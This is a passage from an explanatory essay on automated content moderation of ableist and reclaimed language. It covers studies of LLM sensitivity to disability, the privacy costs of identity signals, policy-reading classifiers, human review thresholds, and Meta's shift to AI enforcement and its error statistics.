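In *Common Sense or Ableism?*, Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) tested something similar for disability, using quiz questions instead of social media posts. One question was about what someone would avoid by eating a light breakfast before work, and the official answer was a full stomach. For a person with Long COVID, indigestion may be the more likely answer. GPT-4o-mini flagged the question as ableist only when the prompt mentioned that the person had Long COVID.

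The full results are much less encouraging than this single example. Halevy and colleagues took 900 questions from three popular tests of common sense. They told GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and GPT-5 that the person in the question was autistic, had Long COVID or had a vision impairment, and asked for the right answer. They then checked whether the models departed from the official answer where disabled annotators thought they should. Balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.5, ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 and averaged about 0.49. On a separate task of flagging ableist questions directly, it averaged 0.47. GPT-5, the newest model, did better on the first task than on the second in only two of nine comparisons.

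The models mostly failed by keeping the official answer, so information about the disability often didn't change their response. The labels were also unreliable. A question counted as ableist if either of two disabled annotators flagged it, and the kappa between annotators with the same disability was never above 0.29. Some of the models' apparent insensitivity may therefore reflect disagreement between annotators.

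### The cost of knowing who is speaking

A platform that wants to give a model the speaker's identity must either ask users or infer it from their posts. Asking means keeping records of who is autistic or gay, and a leak of those records could do more harm than a wrongly hidden comment. European data protection law puts health and sexual orientation in a special category for this reason. Inferring identity creates a similar record without the person's agreement, and some of the entries will be wrong.

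People can also lie. On the gaming site in the earlier example, insiders wrote 100 of every 1,000 uses of the word, 5 of them harmful, and outsiders wrote 900, of which 540 were harmful. Suppose that all the insiders declare their identity and the model passes any use by a declared insider. With honest users, 5% of the posts it passes on that basis are harmful. If the writers of just one in ten of the outsiders' harmful posts falsely claim to be insiders, that adds 54 posts:

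(5 + 54) / (100 + 54) ≈ 38%

The signal quickly becomes less reliable because there are so many outsiders. The same rate of lying would have little effect on the support forum, where outsiders are rare, but the signal is also less useful to a model there.

Stereotyping is harder to measure. Malik and colleagues found that naming the speaker's ethnicity changed some hate speech labels even when it was irrelevant to the post. Similarly, a model told that a writer is autistic might excuse a real insult as bluntness, or treat a calm complaint as a symptom. The speaker's identity also doesn't determine whether a post is ableist, because an autistic person can demean other autistic people, as AUTALIC's annotators thought the writer who claimed to be "basically normal" had done.

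Context from the thread and the community therefore seems a better starting point than a profile of the speaker. Using it requires no new personal data, and if a writer says "I'm an aspie" in the post or just before it, the thread already includes the most relevant fact.

### Written policies

A classifier such as Perspective learns what counts as toxic from its training labels, so changing that standard requires retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 as a pair of models that anyone can download, takes a written policy along with the post and reasons about how the policy applies before giving a label. A platform could write a policy that allows self-descriptions and claims quoted in order to reject them, but not praise of disabled people for ordinary activities. It could later change any of these rules without retraining the model.

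Giving the model a policy directly addresses one rival explanation for apparent keyword errors, that the model applies a different standard from the annotators. It may do less to address the other explanations. A policy can include a rule against flagging reclaimed words, but the model still has to recognise that a word is reclaimed and follow the rule when the post contains a slur.

In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI reported that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model matched the correct labels in 46% of cases in an internal test, compared with 43% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 30% for the general model it was built from. These figures understate accuracy on individual policies, because the test gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would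 get all five right only 47% of the time. The improvement over the general model suggests that training a model to read policies helps. But the figures aren't broken down by reclaimed or quoted speech, so they can't show whether the trained model depends less on keywords.

OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the reasoning model on a complicated risk, and that reasoning about every post is slow and expensive. It said its own systems run small, fast classifiers first and use the reasoning model only on the posts they pick out. The reasoning model can therefore correct the fast classifier when it flags a quotation because of a slur, but not when it passes a polite insult, because that post never reaches the second stage. Amazon's service missed 52% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, so with a first stage like that, even a perfect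 second stage would catch fewer than half of them.

Prompting models to reason step by step has had mixed results. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* reports that asking LLMs to reason this way about use and mention substantially reduced false alarms on counterspeech. In the autism studies, a step-by-step prompt barely changed agreement with annotators. This may be because the tasks differ. The text usually shows whether a writer endorses a quoted claim, so a model can work it out by reasoning. Judging whether a sentence devalues autistic people depends on a view of disability, and more reasoning won't help a model that starts from the wrong view.

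The length of the policy probably matters too. In Röttger and colleagues' study, detailed guidelines helped human annotators agree, but a short definition did not. Models may not respond as people do, but there is little reason to expect one sentence about ableism to be enough for a model when it wasn't enough for nine trained students.

### Personal filters, abstaining and human review

The remaining remedies accept that the model will make mistakes and try to limit the damage.

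A personal filter changes only what one user sees. If it hides a harmless comment containing "cripple", everyone else can still read the comment, and its author isn't penalized. Users can also choose different standards, which is useful for filtering ableism because disabled people disagree about what hurts. Heung and colleagues point out that some disabled activists put up with some hate because it gives them material for educational posts. The researchers recommend letting users inspect and reverse a filter's decisions, and having the filter notify them of things they may need to know about, such as death threats.

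Word filters take work to maintain. Heung and colleagues describe FilterBuddy, a tool that lets creators preview what a filter would catch, add spelling variants and share their lists. These features reduce the work, but the tool still relies on keyword matching. The preview at least lets users see that blocking "herbal" would also hide comments about tea.

Personal filters don't help people whose harmless posts the platform removes. For such decisions, a model can abstain and send uncertain cases to a human reviewer. Suppose that a mistake in either direction has a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of 0.2. If the chance that a post is harmful is *p*, flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, and leaving it up has an expected loss of *p*. Review has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8. On the gaming site, a use of the word with a 54.5% chance of harm would go to a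 reviewer, as would "I'm an ..." at 22%. On the support forum, where the chance is 7.75%, the post would stay up.

The calculation assumes that the model's score equals the probability that a post is toxic. Toxicity scores generally don't, and *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* found that a classifier can give high scores to tweets that only quote or mention hate. A rule that sends only middling scores to human reviewers would miss those tweets. It might work better to send reviewers every flagged post that contains a word with known harmless uses, however high the score. The keyword list would then be used to select posts for review, which is a much better use for it than automatic removal.

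In the earlier calculation for Amazon's service, reviewers would have to read about 832 flagged comments to clear the 740 harmless ones, and they still wouldn't see the eight hateful comments that the service had not flagged.

People don't reliably do better either. Meta's moderators twice removed the Arabic post about reclaimed words, apparently because of two words in its pictures. A reviewer with a few seconds, a word list and no information about the speaker is in much the same position as a classifier. Giving the reviewer more information seems to help. In July 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, recommended that users be able to supply context when they appeal, and that human moderators decide those appeals promptly. A user who can write "I'm autistic, and this is what I call myself" provides the missing fact voluntarily and only when it matters.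 Users could lie, but they would have to do so separately for each post they appeal.

But appeals come after the harm, and many people never file one. Further harm may follow if people regard the first decision as illegitimate. Tech Policy Press describes studies since 2022 that point to what Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School calls an "LLM trust deficit".

### Meta's move to AI moderation

Large platforms are now choosing among these remedies, and Meta has published more than most about the results. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside moderation companies. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are built on large language models (LLMs). heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead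 of human reviewers* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, says that LLMs had already taken over half of all requests for human review, and that Meta planned to raise the share to nine in ten for some kinds of content by the end of the year.

Meta's new systems could handle reclaimed and quoted speech better than the ones they are replacing, which include classifiers that use little context and hurried reviewers who see not much more. Meta says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, and can adapt to slang, regional code words and "niche subcultures". A model that could do this would have had a better chance of handling "tugeges" correctly than a word list did.

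Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives results for three areas, none of which depends much on whether a speaker is quoting a word, reclaiming it or using it as an insult. The systems stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught, cut user reports of celebrity impersonation by 80%, and found more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers while making over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta says it compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only if it consistently does better than current methods, but doesn't say whether the comparison includes a separate test on slurs.

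In November, Meta employees gave the *Guardian* a less favourable account, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). They called the change "a mess" and said that the AI systems handled nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. They also said that it had become harder for users to get mistakes corrected. Some teams had reportedly shrunk by half. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

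Both accounts could be true. The employees see the cases that go wrong and can't say how common they are, while Meta's figure is an average that could conceal a decline in a small category. Suppose that human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, of which 20 involve reclaimed or quoted slurs, and that the AI systems make twice as many mistakes of that kind. (The numbers in the table are invented, apart from the 13%.)

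| Type of post | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed or quoted slurs | 20 | 40 |
| Everything else | 980 | 830 |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 |

A 13% fall in total mistakes is compatible with almost any result for people who use reclaimed slurs about themselves. For example, the total could fall by 13% if the AI systems made no mistakes on reclaimed slurs and did slightly less well on everything else. Meta's statement, as Dupré quotes it, also omits the starting error rate and who decided what counted as a mistake.

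Meta's regular statistics have similar gaps. Since late 2025, Meta has published its "enforcement precision", which it defines as the share of removals that were correct (quoted in Social Media Today). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in twelve was wrong. The report's summary gives no separate figure for hate speech or reclaimed words.

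Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) repeats that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. People post hundreds of billions of items in that time, nearly all of them at no risk of removal, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. For somebody who posts about being a "cripple" or an "aspie", the share of such posts that Meta removes is more useful than this overall rate.

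Precision also depends on the reference labels. If a reviewer would have removed the Arabic post because of its two words, a similar reviewer checking the removal would record it as correct. Labelling can also affect measures of how common violating content is. For example, nudity on Instagram appeared to rise in late 2025 because Meta had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Meta now plans to use AI to help measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. If the measuring model misses the same ableist comments as the enforcing model, those comments will stay up and be missing from the statistics.

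Outside scrutiny of LLM moderation has only begun. The Oversight Board opened a research project in October with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board welcomed the possibility of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations for users, but noted that LLMs have trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language. It has early access to Meta's system on confidential terms, and has asked the public how companies should test such systems and when they should pass a case to a person. CyberWell (2026), an advocacy group that monitors online antisemitism, responded with a comment that also calls for attention to context, but raises concern about popular accounts that repeatedly spread hate. Pressure to catch more of that hate could easily increase false alarms on counterspeech unless someone measures both the hate caught and the false alarms.

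EFF asks companies to audit their systems regularly for bias, especially against marginalised groups and in languages with little training data. A random audit would probably include too few reclaimed and quoted words. If one removal in 500 involved such a word, a sample of 10,000 removals would contain about 20 cases, spread over many languages and several groups. An auditor would need to search for posts containing the words, including posts that stayed up, and have members of the groups concerned label them after seeing the surrounding conversation. The auditor could then report each word's false alarms and misses separately for the AI systems and for the human reviewers they are replacing.
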